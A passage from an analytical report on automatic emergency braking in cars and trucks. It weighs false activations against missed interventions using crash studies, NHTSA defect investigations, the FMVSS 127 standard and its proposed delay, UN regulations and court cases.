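The thesis does draw attention to passengers who stand, as many do on city buses, and whom studies of cars and trucks can ignore. Gong and Wang cite earlier research showing that sudden braking can injure these passengers even at low speed. A bus that brakes in error can therefore hurt someone without any collision. Warranted braking can also injure passengers, which makes the threshold for braking harder to choose than in a car full of people wearing seat belts.

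### How many crashes automatic braking prevents

Automatic brakes also prevent crashes, but researchers can estimate how many only by comparing vehicles with and without the technology. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, made this comparison for trucks weighing at least 33,000 pounds. IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020) covers 62 trucking companies, about 2,000 crashes and more than 2 billion miles from 2017 to 2019. It compares trucks within the same companies, which helps exclude differences in how well companies train and manage their drivers.

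Trucks with automatic emergency braking (AEB) had 41% fewer crashes in which they ran into the back of another vehicle, and 12% fewer crashes of all kinds. The second figure matters more for weighing the two errors, because the total should include crashes in which false activations caused other vehicles to hit these trucks, and it was still lower. The total would not include crashes between other vehicles that swerved or braked to avoid the truck.

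Trucks that only warned the driver did just as well, with 44% fewer rear-end crashes and 22% fewer crashes overall. IIHS had not expected this, because in cars AEB prevents many more crashes than warnings alone. It suggested that the drivers or the particular systems might explain the result. False braking could also have caused some crashes that warnings did not, though the study did not test this. If warnings do work as well as braking in trucks, there is less reason to accept false braking, since a false warning does not slow the truck in front of other traffic.

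The evidence for automatic braking is stronger in cars. A 2016 IIHS study found that automatic emergency braking halved the rate of rear-end crashes and cut the rate of those with injuries by 56%. The study covered early systems, many of which were probably less capable than those carmakers fit today.

Flannagan and colleagues studied severe crashes, those that set off an airbag or changed the car's speed sharply. In a large group of Cadillacs, the cars with automatic braking had 17% fewer such crashes than the same models without it. They also made a rougher comparison for the 1,021 cars in the main study. These had two severe frontal crashes, compared with the 11 crashes into something ahead that would be expected from an earlier study of cars without automatic braking. A reduction of more than 80% is hard to believe when the larger group showed 17%. The Cadillac owners may have been more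 careful drivers, and two crashes are too few to support a percentage.

The Virginia Tech result has a similar weakness. Grove and colleagues identified no rear-end crashes of the kind the trucks' systems were meant to prevent, but trucks without automatic braking might well have had none in 3 million miles either. The trucks in the IIHS study had only about one crash of any kind per million miles.

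None of these studies measured both errors in the same vehicles. The best figures for false braking in trucks come from systems sold in 2013, and the estimate of crashes prevented comes from trucks on the road four to six years later, some of which may have had newer systems. A regulator could not combine these figures to calculate whether a particular maker had set its threshold too high or too low.

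### How US defect investigations compare

Regulators usually learn about false activations from drivers. When NHTSA sees a pattern in complaints, it can open a preliminary evaluation and ask the manufacturer for its records. The next stage is an engineering analysis, which the agency must conduct before it can demand a recall (Carrier Management, 2024).

| Vehicles | Stage reached | Reports | Reports per 1,000 vehicles | Reports involving a crash |
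|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–22 (cruise control) | Closed, June 2026 | 25,900 | 37 | 0 |
| Freightliner Cascadia and Western Star 5700, 2017–22 | Engineering analysis, October 2025 | 347 | 1.4 | 24 |
| Honda CR-V, 2017–22, and Accord, 2018–22 | Engineering analysis, April 2024 | 2,876 | About 1 | 47 |
| Honda Insight, 2019–22, and Passport, 2019–23 | Engineering analysis, January 2025 | 475 | 1.6 | 3 |
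| Nissan Rogue | Investigation opened, September 2019 | More than 840 | 1.5 | 14 |

Carrier Management describes the 2,876 reports about the CR-V and Accord as consumer complaints. NHTSA said it had received 1,294 complaints, so the larger number probably includes Honda's own records.

### Tesla and Freightliner

The Tesla case had by far the most reports, though it concerned cruise control rather than AEB. Complaints began to climb in November 2021, a few months after Tesla stopped using radar in these cars and began to rely on cameras alone. NHTSA found that some of the behavior in Tesla's complaint and field data corresponded with that change, but did not say that removing the radar caused the problem.

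In February and March 2022, just as the investigation was starting, Tesla released two software updates meant to reduce unexpected braking. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates probably explain much of the decline, but public attention had also faded, and drivers may have grown used to the braking or stopped using cruise control where it happened.

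NHTSA viewed the braking as largely harmless. It reasoned that the cars had stayed in their lanes and that the gap to the vehicles behind had not shrunk enough to cause a collision. The agency took no action against Tesla, and its closing summary does not mention Tesla arguing that the braking was harmless.

The Freightliner investigation involved about one report for every 75 in the Tesla investigation, yet NHTSA moved it to the more serious stage. Daimler, which makes the trucks, argued that the vast majority of false activations were very brief and slowed the truck by 5 mph. Tesla drivers typically reported larger drops in speed. But 24 of the truck reports involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death.

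Daimler may be right about the typical case, since the false activations in the Virginia Tech trucks were also brief. But the typical case is a poor guide to the total harm if most of that harm comes from a few trucks that brake hard or stop in moving traffic. NHTSA was still investigating in 2026, and its October 2025 notice mentions no fix.

The most useful evidence in the case compares suppliers. Daimler sold these trucks with either one of three versions of its own Detroit Assurance system or OnGuard, one of the two systems in the Virginia Tech study. NHTSA found that all three Detroit Assurance versions were failing at similar rates, while OnGuard had a significantly lower rate of claims in the same models and years. News coverage and drivers' willingness to complain should be similar for the same trucks, so the difference probably comes from the systems.

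This weakens any claim that automatic braking unavoidably produces false activations at Detroit Assurance's rate. It does not show which system is safer, because OnGuard may have better sensors or software, or it may simply have a higher threshold for braking and therefore miss more real dangers. NHTSA's notice gives no figures for missed interventions by either system, so it cannot be used to tell which explanation is right.

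Automatic braking in trucks may still prevent far more deaths than it causes. IIHS counted 119 deaths in 2018 from large trucks running into the back of passenger vehicles. If AEB reduced those deaths by the same 41% as the crashes, it would save up to 49 lives a year, whereas there was one reported death in the whole Freightliner investigation. The gap is large even allowing for many unreported cases. But Daimler's customers could have had OnGuard instead of Detroit Assurance, so it is fairer to compare how many crashes each system prevents and causes.

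### Honda and Nissan

When NHTSA opened its investigation of the Honda CR-V and Accord in February 2022, it had 278 complaints of inadvertent braking, six of them alleging a crash (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, NHTSA, 2022). When it upgraded the investigation in April 2024, it had 1,294 complaints, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. Adding Honda's records brought the totals to 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries, and the agency extended the investigation to later model years.

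Honda suggested that some customers might not have understood the braking system and its limitations. NHTSA answered that many owners said their dealers could not reproduce the braking or called it normal. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) shows the two sides repeating this exchange almost word for word over the Insight and Passport. Honda's argument is somewhat persuasive when there was a vehicle ahead and the driver merely thought the car had braked too soon, but much less so when the road was empty, because understanding the system would not make that braking useful.

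Honda later gave a different explanation. On July 24, 2026, American Honda's *Product Update* (2026), a service bulletin for technicians, announced new braking software for 2017–19 CR-Vs and 2018–20 Accords and said that "software programming issues" might cause unexpected deceleration. Blank (2026), the company's manager of campaigns and recalls, used nearly the same words in a message to dealers that day, also titled *Product Update*. He said that Honda expected to start notifying owners in late August.

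A week later, American Honda replaced the bulletin with a second version of its *Product Update* (2026), which no longer mentioned programming issues. The new version said the update would "enhance driver experience" by changing when and how much the car slows down. It also said the update covered cruise control and a system for keeping the car on the road, as well as emergency braking. Both versions list the same program numbers, so Honda seems to have changed the description but not the software.

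The revised wording at least makes it clearer that the fix retunes the system by changing when the car brakes and how hard. Retuning can reduce false activations but make the system miss more real dangers. Neither bulletin reports how the new software performs in real emergencies, so owners cannot tell whether Honda has improved the system's ability to recognize danger or only made it less likely to brake.

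Honda called the fix a product update, not a recall, and it covers only some of the model years that NHTSA was investigating. Miami Herald's *Honda Wins 8-Year Phantom Braking Lawsuit Covering CR-V and Accord* reported that the models and years covered by the fix are the same as those in an owners' class action that Honda won before a jury. Honda had argued that an imperfect system is not necessarily defective in law, according to Carscoops' *CR-V And Accord Owners Lose Eight-Year Phantom Braking Case Against Honda*.

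Nissan had also offered new software without a recall. When NHTSA began investigating more than 550,000 Rogues in September 2019, the company said it had consulted the agency, looked into the problem itself and told customers about a free update. Claims Journal reported that NHTSA would examine both the cause of the braking and whether Nissan's response was adequate. There were already reports of 14 crashes and five injuries. When owners have to request an update or hear about it from a dealer, many cars keep the old software. Nobody notifies the people in the cars behind, who are most at risk from it.

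Crashes seem to have influenced NHTSA more than the number of reports did. The agency closed the Tesla case, the only one in the table with no known crash, despite 25,900 reports. It pursued the Insight and Passport with only three alleged crashes among 475 reports. Hyundai's recall of May 2026 also followed reports of crashes. But five investigations and a recall are too few to establish a rule, and the Tesla case also differed in that reports had almost stopped by the time NHTSA closed it.

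### Why complaints are a poor measure

Complaint counts are a poor measure of how often vehicles brake wrongly, because nobody knows how far the vehicles traveled or how many times their brakes acted correctly. Dividing by the number of vehicles helps only slightly. All four AEB investigations in the table come to between 1 and 1.6 reports per 1,000 vehicles, even though they involve different makers, sensors and kinds of vehicle. The similar rates may reflect how often people complain, or the point at which NHTSA opens an investigation, more than how often the brakes act in error.

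Most false activations probably go unreported. Company A's system had the lowest measured rate in the Virginia Tech study, with one false activation in 38,605 hours. If 250,000 trucks each drove 2,000 hours a year and braked wrongly at that rate, there would be about 13,000 false activations a year, or about 340,000 at Company B's rate. Daimler told NHTSA of 315 reports covering six model years. These are different systems, and Company A's rate is based on a single event, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that drivers report only a small fraction of false activations.

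The fraction also depends on who collects the reports. NHTSA received fewer than 5% of the known Tesla reports directly from drivers, compared with about 9% for Freightliner, 22% for the Insight and Passport, and perhaps 45% for the CR-V and Accord. If NHTSA had looked only at its own complaints, it would have ranked the CR-V and Accord above the Teslas.

Publicity also distorts complaint counts. Tesla complaints to NHTSA rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by February 16, 2022, and the agency noted that they had coincided with a recall, the opening of its own investigation and related news stories. Complaints about the CR-V and Accord more than quadrupled in the two years after that investigation opened. Some of the increase must reflect new incidents, but owners who read about an investigation are also more likely to report earlier ones.

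Complaints can be wrong about individual events too. A driver who never noticed a cyclist may sincerely report that the car braked for nothing. The Virginia Tech researchers could check the video, so their small sample is better than thousands of complaints for estimating what share of activations are false. NHTSA also counts each vehicle only once in its totals, so a car that has braked wrongly ten times adds just one to the count.

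The most serious gap in the data is crashes among the vehicles behind the braking car. Suppose a car brakes for no reason, the next driver stops in time, and a third car hits the second. The first driver may continue without knowing about the crash, and the police may record that the third driver was following too closely. The crash will not appear in the complaint or the first car's data. NHTSA identified no collisions in the Tesla case, but this does not establish that there were none. The Virginia Tech study could also have missed such crashes, since its cameras filmed the driver and the road ahead but not the road behind.

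## How do vehicle safety standards weigh the two errors?

FMVSS 127, the US standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB) in new cars and light trucks, has demanding tests for missed interventions but only two simple tests for wrongful interventions. NHTSA left preventing other wrongful interventions to carmakers, whom it can investigate if their vehicles prove defective. Carmakers argued in response that the strict tests would cause wrongful braking.

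### What FMVSS 127 requires

| | Against missed interventions | Against wrongful interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Test situations | Three with a vehicle ahead (stopped, slower or braking) and four with a pedestrian | A steel plate in the road, and a gap between two parked vehicles |
| Light | Daylight for vehicles, daylight and darkness for pedestrians | Daylight |
| To pass | No contact | No more than 0.25 g of braking beyond the driver's own |
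| Outside the tests | The brakes must still operate at up to 145 km/h (90 mph) for vehicles and 73 km/h (45 mph) for pedestrians | No requirement |

Up to 80 km/h (50 mph), the car must avoid hitting the vehicle ahead with no help from the driver. In the tests that go up to 100 km/h, the tester also presses the brake, and the car must add whatever braking force is missing. In one of the hardest tests, both vehicles are traveling at 80 km/h, as little as 12 meters apart, when the one in front brakes at up to 0.5 g (1 g is 9.8 m/s²).

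NHTSA has no tests above 100 km/h and does not specify how much speed the car must lose at those speeds. It calculated that a car that can just stop in time from 80 km/h would hit a stationary vehicle at 119 km/h if it had been traveling at 145 km/h. Even so, the risk of a death would fall from almost 20% to 6.8%.

NHTSA first proposed a braking requirement with no upper speed limit. Honda and Porsche objected that requiring systems to brake at any speed would lead them to misidentify objects and brake unnecessarily. Persuaded by this risk, the agency capped the requirement at 145 km/h, slightly above the highest US speed limit. It chose a much lower cap for pedestrians, partly because it is hard to tell a person about to be hit from one standing on the sidewalk.

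### The two tests for wrongful braking

In one test, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate 2.4 meters wide, 3.7 meters long and 25 millimeters thick. A similar plate made a Freightliner truck brake hard on NHTSA's test track, though FMVSS 127 does not cover trucks that heavy. In the other, the car passes between two stationary vehicles 4.5 meters apart, as it might on a street with cars parked on both sides.

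Consumer Reports wanted NHTSA to allow no added braking, because passengers would notice braking of 0.25 g and it could distract the driver. NHTSA replied that gentle braking is hard to distinguish from wind and engine drag, and that anything below 0.25 g was unlikely to cause a crash. The first reason is not very convincing, since NHTSA's pedestrian tests treat 0.15 g as a reliable sign that the brakes have come on.

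The limit also restricts how hard the car brakes but not how long it brakes. A car braking at just under 0.25 g loses about 5.5 mph every second. A car that lost 10 mph over three seconds, at the mild end of the Tesla complaints, was braking at about 0.15 g, which would be within the limit.

Several carmakers and their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, opposed both tests. The Automotive Safety Council, which represents suppliers, argued that a maker could program a car to pass any specific false-activation test. Makers could also program cars to pass the collision tests, but a car that reliably stops for a test vehicle will probably stop for many real ones too, while programming a car not to brake for a steel plate does not help it avoid braking for a bridge or a shadow.

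NHTSA accepted that its two false-activation tests were "by no means comprehensive" and kept them to stop known faults from returning. Adding a few more would not have shown how often cars brake wrongly in traffic, because such errors are rare and scattered across ordinary driving. Testers can stage an emergency and learn within a few runs whether the car stops. But to be 95% confident that a car brakes wrongly less than once in 40,000 miles, roughly the rate of the worse truck system in the Virginia Tech study, they would have to drive it about 120,000 miles without a false activation. At 50 mph, that would take 100 days of nonstop driving.

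The number of tests on each side is therefore weak evidence of how much NHTSA cares about each error. It matters more whether the agency has another way to detect wrongful braking, and whether the collision tests make such braking more common.

### The dispute over avoiding all contact

Carmakers argued that a car that must never touch the vehicle ahead has to decide to brake earlier, based on worse evidence. Honda explained that a distant object covers fewer camera pixels, and that small errors in combining camera and radar data grow with distance. At long range, the software may place a car from the next lane in the same lane as the vehicle it controls. Bosch, which supplies braking systems, reported that its results became hard to reproduce above about 75 km/h.

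NHTSA's own figures support part of this argument. To avoid hitting a stationary vehicle, a car going 80 km/h and braking at 0.7 g has to start braking about 37 meters away, or 1.66 seconds before impact. Seiniger estimates that a driver can still steer around the vehicle until about one second before impact. NHTSA answered that steering works only if an adjacent lane is free and the driver can handle the maneuver. That is a good reason to brake for an inattentive driver, but it doesn't help a driver who had already planned to change lanes.

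Carmakers asked for two kinds of relief that would have had very different effects on when a car must brake. One was to permit contact at up to 10 km/h (6 mph), which NHTSA (2024) refused in its response to their petitions. For a car traveling at 80 km/h and braking at 0.7 g, that allowance would delay the start of braking by only about half a meter, or 0.025 seconds. So short a delay seems unlikely to prevent many false activations.

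The other kind was a "hybrid" standard, which would require no contact at low speeds but only a reduction in speed at higher ones. This could let the car wait much longer before braking, but impacts would be harder. For pedestrians, the Alliance suggested no contact up to 30 km/h and, above that, impacts at no more than 25 km/h, which it calculated would keep the risk of serious injury well below 10%.

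NHTSA rejected this, writing that "striking a person with a vehicle is not acceptable at any speed". It cannot have meant this literally, since it also capped pedestrian braking at 73 km/h. A literal reading would give a miss infinite weight, and the threshold formula would then have the car brake at the slightest sign of danger. But NHTSA's wording does treat hitting a pedestrian as an error to rule out, and wrongful braking as one to keep within reasonable limits.

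### One run or several

Carmakers also wanted a car to pass if it succeeded in five runs out of seven. This may have mattered more than the 10 km/h allowance. A car that avoids contact in 95% of runs would pass a five-of-seven test 99.6% of the time. If it had to succeed in all 20 single runs at different speeds and in different situations, it would fail at least once 64% of the time.

A maker whose cars must succeed every time needs a safety margin, and can get one by making them brake earlier. The Alliance pointed out that brake timing varied by at least 0.15 seconds in NHTSA's own tests of three vehicles. Those tests were at low speeds, but a car at 80 km/h that braked 0.15 seconds too late would hit the target at about 24 km/h. NHTSA replied that makers control how much their vehicles vary, and that existing systems vary because nobody had designed them to meet this standard. It had earlier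 argued that repeated attempts suit new technology, but that drivers should expect a mature system to work the first time on a test track in good conditions.

To show that carmakers could comply, NHTSA tested six vehicles from model years 2023 and 2024. The best was a Toyota Corolla Hybrid, which avoided a stopped vehicle in every run at up to 80 km/h. When both vehicles were traveling at 80 km/h and the one ahead braked hard, the Corolla hit it in three of five runs, but only at 2.5 to 5.1 km/h. Others did much worse. A BMW iX barely slowed in two of its five runs at about 40 km/h, hitting the stopped target at 39 and 40 km/h.

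These results make it plausible that carmakers could meet the collision requirements by 2029. However, NHTSA's account of the research covers only how well the Corolla avoided vehicles and pedestrians in collision tests, not how often it braked unnecessarily. It therefore doesn't show whether a car tuned to pass the tests would brake wrongly more often. Carmakers did not supply that figure either, and they based their warnings about false activations mostly on engineering arguments about sensors.

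### Who would deal with false activations?

NHTSA wrote that it "does not expect that false activation would occur for well-designed systems". Honda had given the example of a car parked on the right where the road bends left, so that the parked car appears to be straight ahead. NHTSA answered that software can work out the shape of the road and that the system receives more data as the car gets closer. The point about software is sound, but more data helps only if the car can wait before acting, and the no-contact requirement limits how long it can wait.

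The agency also said that makers remain responsible for false activations, and that vehicles with "excessive" numbers of them may have a safety defect. It did not say how many would be excessive, so makers have to guess when a car brakes wrongly too often, although they can tell exactly when it fails to brake well enough.

Makers also face consequences for the two errors at different times. A maker cannot certify a new model that it knows will fail the collision tests. But a model that brakes when it shouldn't may go on sale and cause crashes before any investigation begins, and investigations are slow. NHTSA took more than two years to upgrade its Honda CR-V and Accord investigation to an engineering analysis.

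The best defense of this arrangement is that makers already have strong reasons to avoid wrongful interventions, because drivers complain about them and may sue. NHTSA wrote that makers of other technologies had limited false positives without a specific requirement. The Alliance, an industry group, also argued in 2022 that the false-activation tests NHTSA was considering for its car ratings were unnecessary, because makers would keep false positives low to satisfy customers.

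If these pressures lead makers to set the intervention threshold too high, a regulator can help by acting only to reduce misses. Strict collision tests and light false-activation tests would then be the right combination, even if NHTSA valued both errors equally. But a regulator can also cause makers to set the threshold too low, and it needs to measure both errors to know when that has happened.

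### Process documents and stored data

NHTSA considered two other ways to control wrongful braking, either of which could have replaced its two track tests. One was to make carmakers keep documents showing that they had followed recognized engineering processes to prevent it. These processes included ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, and ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a car mistaking a bridge for a truck.

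Volkswagen and the supplier ZF supported the idea because makers can best prevent false activations during development. Mitsubishi objected that nobody can predict every situation that might cause one. FCA, the maker of Jeep and Ram vehicles, argued that a safety standard should apply to the finished vehicle and not to how its maker developed it. Honda and the Alliance also opposed the idea.

NHTSA chose to keep the track tests. It thought makers who followed such processes in good faith would probably build safer systems, but said it could already request the documents when investigating a defect or questioning whether a vehicle met the standard. That gives the agency access to whatever documents exist, usually after something has gone wrong, but does not require makers to follow those processes.

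The other option was to make cars store data whenever automatic braking cut their speed by more than 20 km/h (12 mph). The NTSB and IIHS supported storing the data. The NTSB warned that without it, investigators would find it extremely hard to tell whether these systems were engaged during a crash. Among the opponents, Bosch said a recorder cannot show whether the system's decision was reasonable. Volkswagen said that judging this would usually require camera images, which most current vehicles cannot store.

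Volkswagen's objection is serious, because without video Gong and Wang had to use indirect rules to classify the London bus events. The 20 km/h trigger would also have excluded most false activations, since those in the Virginia Tech trucks cut speed by only 2.9 mph on average, even in the worse system. But the braking most likely to cause a crash would often have met the trigger. Even a record without images would have shown when the system braked and how hard, so researchers could at least have counted severe activations and compared one model with another.

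NHTSA put off the question, saying it could later revise its general rules on crash recorders and weigh the need for data against privacy and cost. In the meantime, it can require manufacturers to hand over the data they already collect.

Consumer Reports and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a coalition of consumer groups and insurers, had asked for documents and stored data in addition to track tests. Their suggestion was better because a track test checks for particular faults, while stored data from cars in use could show how often all the others occur. NHTSA treated the methods as alternatives and kept the track tests, which reveal the least about how often cars brake wrongly.

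### What the benefit estimate leaves out

NHTSA estimates that the standard will prevent 362 deaths and 24,321 injuries. It describes these in one place as yearly figures and in another as the total over the lifetime of all vehicles from one model year. The two totals will be roughly equal once every vehicle on the road meets the standard, which will take many years after the deadline. About two-thirds of the lives saved would be pedestrians', and 84% of the injuries prevented would be minor.

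These savings are in addition to those from the AEB that carmakers already fit. NHTSA values them at $6.18 billion to $7.61 billion, depending on how much it discounts future benefits, against costs of $354 million for better software in every vehicle and an extra radar in about 5% of them. The tables have no entry for people hurt when a car brakes wrongly, or for damage to the vehicles behind.

If false activations caused only minor injuries, which NHTSA values at about $66,000 each, they would have to cause roughly 130,000 per model year to cancel the standard's net benefit. That is more than six times the number of minor injuries the standard is expected to prevent.

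The Honda investigation covered about 3 million CR-Vs and Accords and found 93 incidents with injuries. As a rough estimate, if only one in 50 such incidents came to light, the same rate among the roughly 15 million light vehicles sold in the United States each year would mean about 23,000 incidents. The true number could be higher over a vehicle's whole life, and some of the injuries would be serious. But only the false activations that the standard adds should count against it, and it would probably still do far more good than harm.

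The omission matters more when choosing between versions of the standard. NHTSA's four regulatory alternatives differ in how they protect pedestrians, for instance by requiring protection only in daylight or adding tests in which the car is turning. They don't differ in how much contact they allow. Mitsubishi argued that for the people in the cars, a 10 km/h impact carries about the same risk of severe injury as no impact. If so, eliminating the last few kilometers per hour of impact speed would save few lives, and even a small increase in wrongful braking could outweigh that benefit. NHTSA would need estimates of both effects to decide.

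### How the UN regulations differ

Many countries outside the United States apply UN vehicle regulations. Regulation No. 152 covers AEB in passenger cars and vans, and No. 131 covers trucks and buses. No. 152 originally allowed an impact at 35 km/h from a starting speed of 60 km/h. At a braking rate of 0.7 g, this lets the car start braking about 0.4 seconds later than if it had to stop completely. Later revisions also allow a failed test run to be repeated.

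Both UN regulations test for wrongful interventions much as the American standard does, by having the vehicle drive between two others. No. 152 also tests for them on a curved road and in a turn. It demands less than FMVSS 127 on missed interventions but checks for wrongful ones in a wider range of situations, although it has no counterpart to the steel plate test among the scenarios NHTSA describes.

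Several carmakers and suppliers asked NHTSA to adopt the UN approach. It refused because it believed that allowing contact would lead to deaths. It added that the United States was not a party to the agreement behind No. 152, and that the regulation was years older than NHTSA's proposal. Cars had improved since then, which was some reason to set a stricter standard.

That does not explain why NHTSA declined the UN's additional tests for wrongful braking, which it could have added without weakening its collision tests. NHTSA agreed that the curve and the turn were realistic, but replied that regulation cannot test every situation. Yet Honda had predicted false activations in exactly this situation, a curve with a parked car. This suggests more strongly than the number of tests does that NHTSA gave wrongful interventions less attention than it could have. Even the UN's extra tests, however,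 would not have measured how often cars brake wrongly in traffic.

### From the 2024 rule to a proposed delay

NHTSA issued the standard in May 2024 and gave most carmakers until September 2029 to comply. It had first proposed three years for most requirements and four for the rest. It extended the deadline partly to give carmakers time to design systems that brake by mistake less often.

The Alliance, Toyota, Volkswagen and the small sports-car maker Glickenhaus petitioned for changes. In November 2024 NHTSA clarified some details but refused to allow low-speed contact, repeated runs or a manual off-switch. It noted that the Corolla cost less than the average new car, and cited IIHS tests at 70 km/h in which the share of vehicles that always avoided a stationary vehicle rose from 10% for the 2023 model year to 56% for 2024. It also relied on its power to require technology that manufacturers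 have not fully developed, a power that a federal appeals court recognized in 1972.

In one clarification that affects wrongful braking, NHTSA removed the word "imminent" from the collision test for vehicles to make clear that the test sets no requirement for when the brakes come on. A car that brakes needlessly early can therefore pass as easily as one that brakes at the last safe moment.

In January 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) asked the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the standard. According to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, asked the court in February to pause the case while the department reviewed the standard. The carmakers did not object, and the court agreed four days later. In March 2026, the department told the court it was preparing amendments.

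NHTSA announced a proposal to delay its automatic emergency braking requirement on November 24, 2026. *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says the deadline would move to September 2031 for major carmakers and September 2032 for small ones. Despite the title, the 2029 deadline stands until the agency issues a final rule. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said that the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". Early tests of 2025 models had shown that cars still did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light.

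Both findings may be correct, even though this one seems to reverse what NHTSA said two years earlier. IIHS recorded the improvement with a single stationary target at 70 km/h, and the standard is harder to meet than that test. The Corolla's results had already suggested that the difficulty lay with braking vehicles.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary and urged NHTSA not to weaken the standard. It pointed out that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB, and that NHTSA's parent department was speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking. The 90% figure is weaker support than it seems, because most of those systems were not designed to meet FMVSS 127. The carmakers' earlier voluntary commitment covered tests only up to 40 km/h.

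However, based on NHTSA's estimate, the delay could lead to 724 more deaths and about 48,600 more injuries over the lifetimes of two model years of vehicles if no vehicle met the standard before its deadline. The actual numbers should be lower, since NHTSA expected many models to comply early as makers redesigned them. The delay might also prevent some wrongful braking, but nobody can yet say how much.

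NHTSA has asked carmakers and the public for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. Responses are due within 60 days of the proposal's publication. Carmakers hold most of this data, and they have an interest in showing that the standard would cause false activations. Because the agency did not require cars to store data on automatic braking, it will have little independent evidence to check their figures against.

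## Whom do courts and the public hold responsible?

People hurt in a crash face much the same difficulty as NHTSA, because the manufacturer usually holds the best evidence of what a vehicle's brakes did. Courts have still heard suits over both missed and wrongful interventions. Those who sue over a missed intervention have usually suffered a serious injury or lost a relative. Most of those who sue over wrongful interventions are uninjured owners who say they paid too much for a car that brakes when it shouldn't.

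| Case | Error alleged | Claim | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Varela v. FCA*, Arizona | Missed: the Jeep had no automatic emergency braking (AEB) | Death and injury | The suit may proceed (2022) |
| *Benavides v. Tesla*, Florida | Missed: the car did not brake for a parked SUV | Death and injury | $243 million verdict (2025), under appeal |
| Daimler pedestrian case | Missed: the truck had no pedestrian braking | Death | Verdict for Daimler (2026) |
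| Nissan class actions | Wrongful | Faulty cars | Class orders vacated (2024), then a settlement in principle (2025) |
| *Cadena v. American Honda* | Wrongful | Overpayment | Mostly for Honda, one claim undecided (2026) |
| Tesla, Illinois | Wrongful | Concealing a fault from buyers | One of three claims survives |
| Tesla, Australia | Wrongful, among other faults | Overpayment | Pending |

Wrongful interventions account for far more claimants than missed interventions, as one would expect, since drivers notice them. But the largest award in the table was for a missed intervention.

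### Suing over brakes a car never had

In 2015 a Jeep Grand Cherokee ran into Melissa Varela's stopped car at high speed, injuring her and killing her four-year-old daughter. According to *Varela v. FCA US LLC, et al* (Montgomery, 2022), the Arizona Supreme Court's opinion, the Jeep's driver had tried to brake and steer clear only at the last moment. The Jeep was a Limited without automatic emergency braking, which FCA sold as an option on the Limited but fitted as standard on two other versions of the model.

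Varela sued for negligence and defective design, among other things, arguing that AEB would have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Her lawyer told Insurance Journal (2022) that the system cost carmakers about $100 and that FCA had bundled it with a moonroof and leather seats. FCA blamed "an inattentive driver" and said that AEB cannot prevent every crash.

FCA first argued that federal law barred the suit. In the United States, federal law overrides conflicting state law, including the law of injury claims, under a principle called preemption. In 2000, the US Supreme Court applied it in *Geier v. American Honda* to block a suit over a missing airbag. The Department of Transportation had deliberately let makers choose among several kinds of restraint because it thought a mix would be safer, and a verdict requiring airbags would have defeated that plan. FCA argued that NHTSA had made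 a similar choice in 2017, when it refused a petition to require AEB in all light vehicles.

The Arizona court disagreed. NHTSA had refused to require AEB because carmakers were already adopting it voluntarily, a rule would have taken three years or longer, and the agency had more urgent work. It had not decided that drivers would be safer if carmakers could leave AEB out. Montgomery reasoned that since NHTSA wanted AEB in cars quickly, a verdict for Varela might even give carmakers a "complementary shove" toward installing it.

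The court decided only that Varela could sue, and did not consider whether FCA had done anything wrong. It also relied on the absence of a federal standard, but there will be one once FMVSS 127 takes effect. Carmakers may then argue that meeting the standard makes them immune from such suits. That argument looks weak, because the court also quoted a 2020 proposal in which NHTSA said that a minimum standard would leave states free to demand more through injury claims.

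### When is a design defective?

A claimant whose suit survives preemption must still show that the design was defective. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the business federation filed in support of Tesla, describes the two tests Florida courts use. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that without it the product was not reasonably safe. Florida courts judge a product by what engineers knew when the maker built it, not when the crash happened.

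The consumer-expectations test seems better suited to wrongful interventions than to failures to brake. Hardly anyone expects a car to stop on an empty road. It is much harder to say which hazards buyers expected a car to brake for in 2014 or 2019, when many cars had no automatic braking.

The risk-utility test is similar to the threshold formula, because the alternative design will also make errors. Someone suing over a missed intervention or a false activation should have to count the errors that the alternative would add, whether those are extra false activations from a more sensitive system or missed dangers from a less sensitive one.

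Varela's case looks strong on this test if her lawyer was right about the cost. If preventing a death is worth $12 million, a $100 system that did no harm would pay for itself by preventing one death for every 120,000 cars. FCA could hardly call the system impractical when it was selling it on other versions of the same Jeep. But a fair comparison would also include how often that early system braked unnecessarily.

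### Tesla's $243 million verdict

On April 25, 2019, George McGee dropped his phone while driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. As he bent to look for it, the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured.

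Jurors found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and McGee 67% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). They awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo as Tesla's share of about $129 million in losses. They also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and deter others.

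The claimants said the car should have had three more features: geofencing to lock McGee out of Autopilot on that road, a camera to check that he was watching the road, and automatic brakes that responded to hazards outside the car's lane. The brakes would have had to work while McGee was pressing the accelerator. The jury therefore held Tesla partly responsible for building a car that did not override its driver enough.

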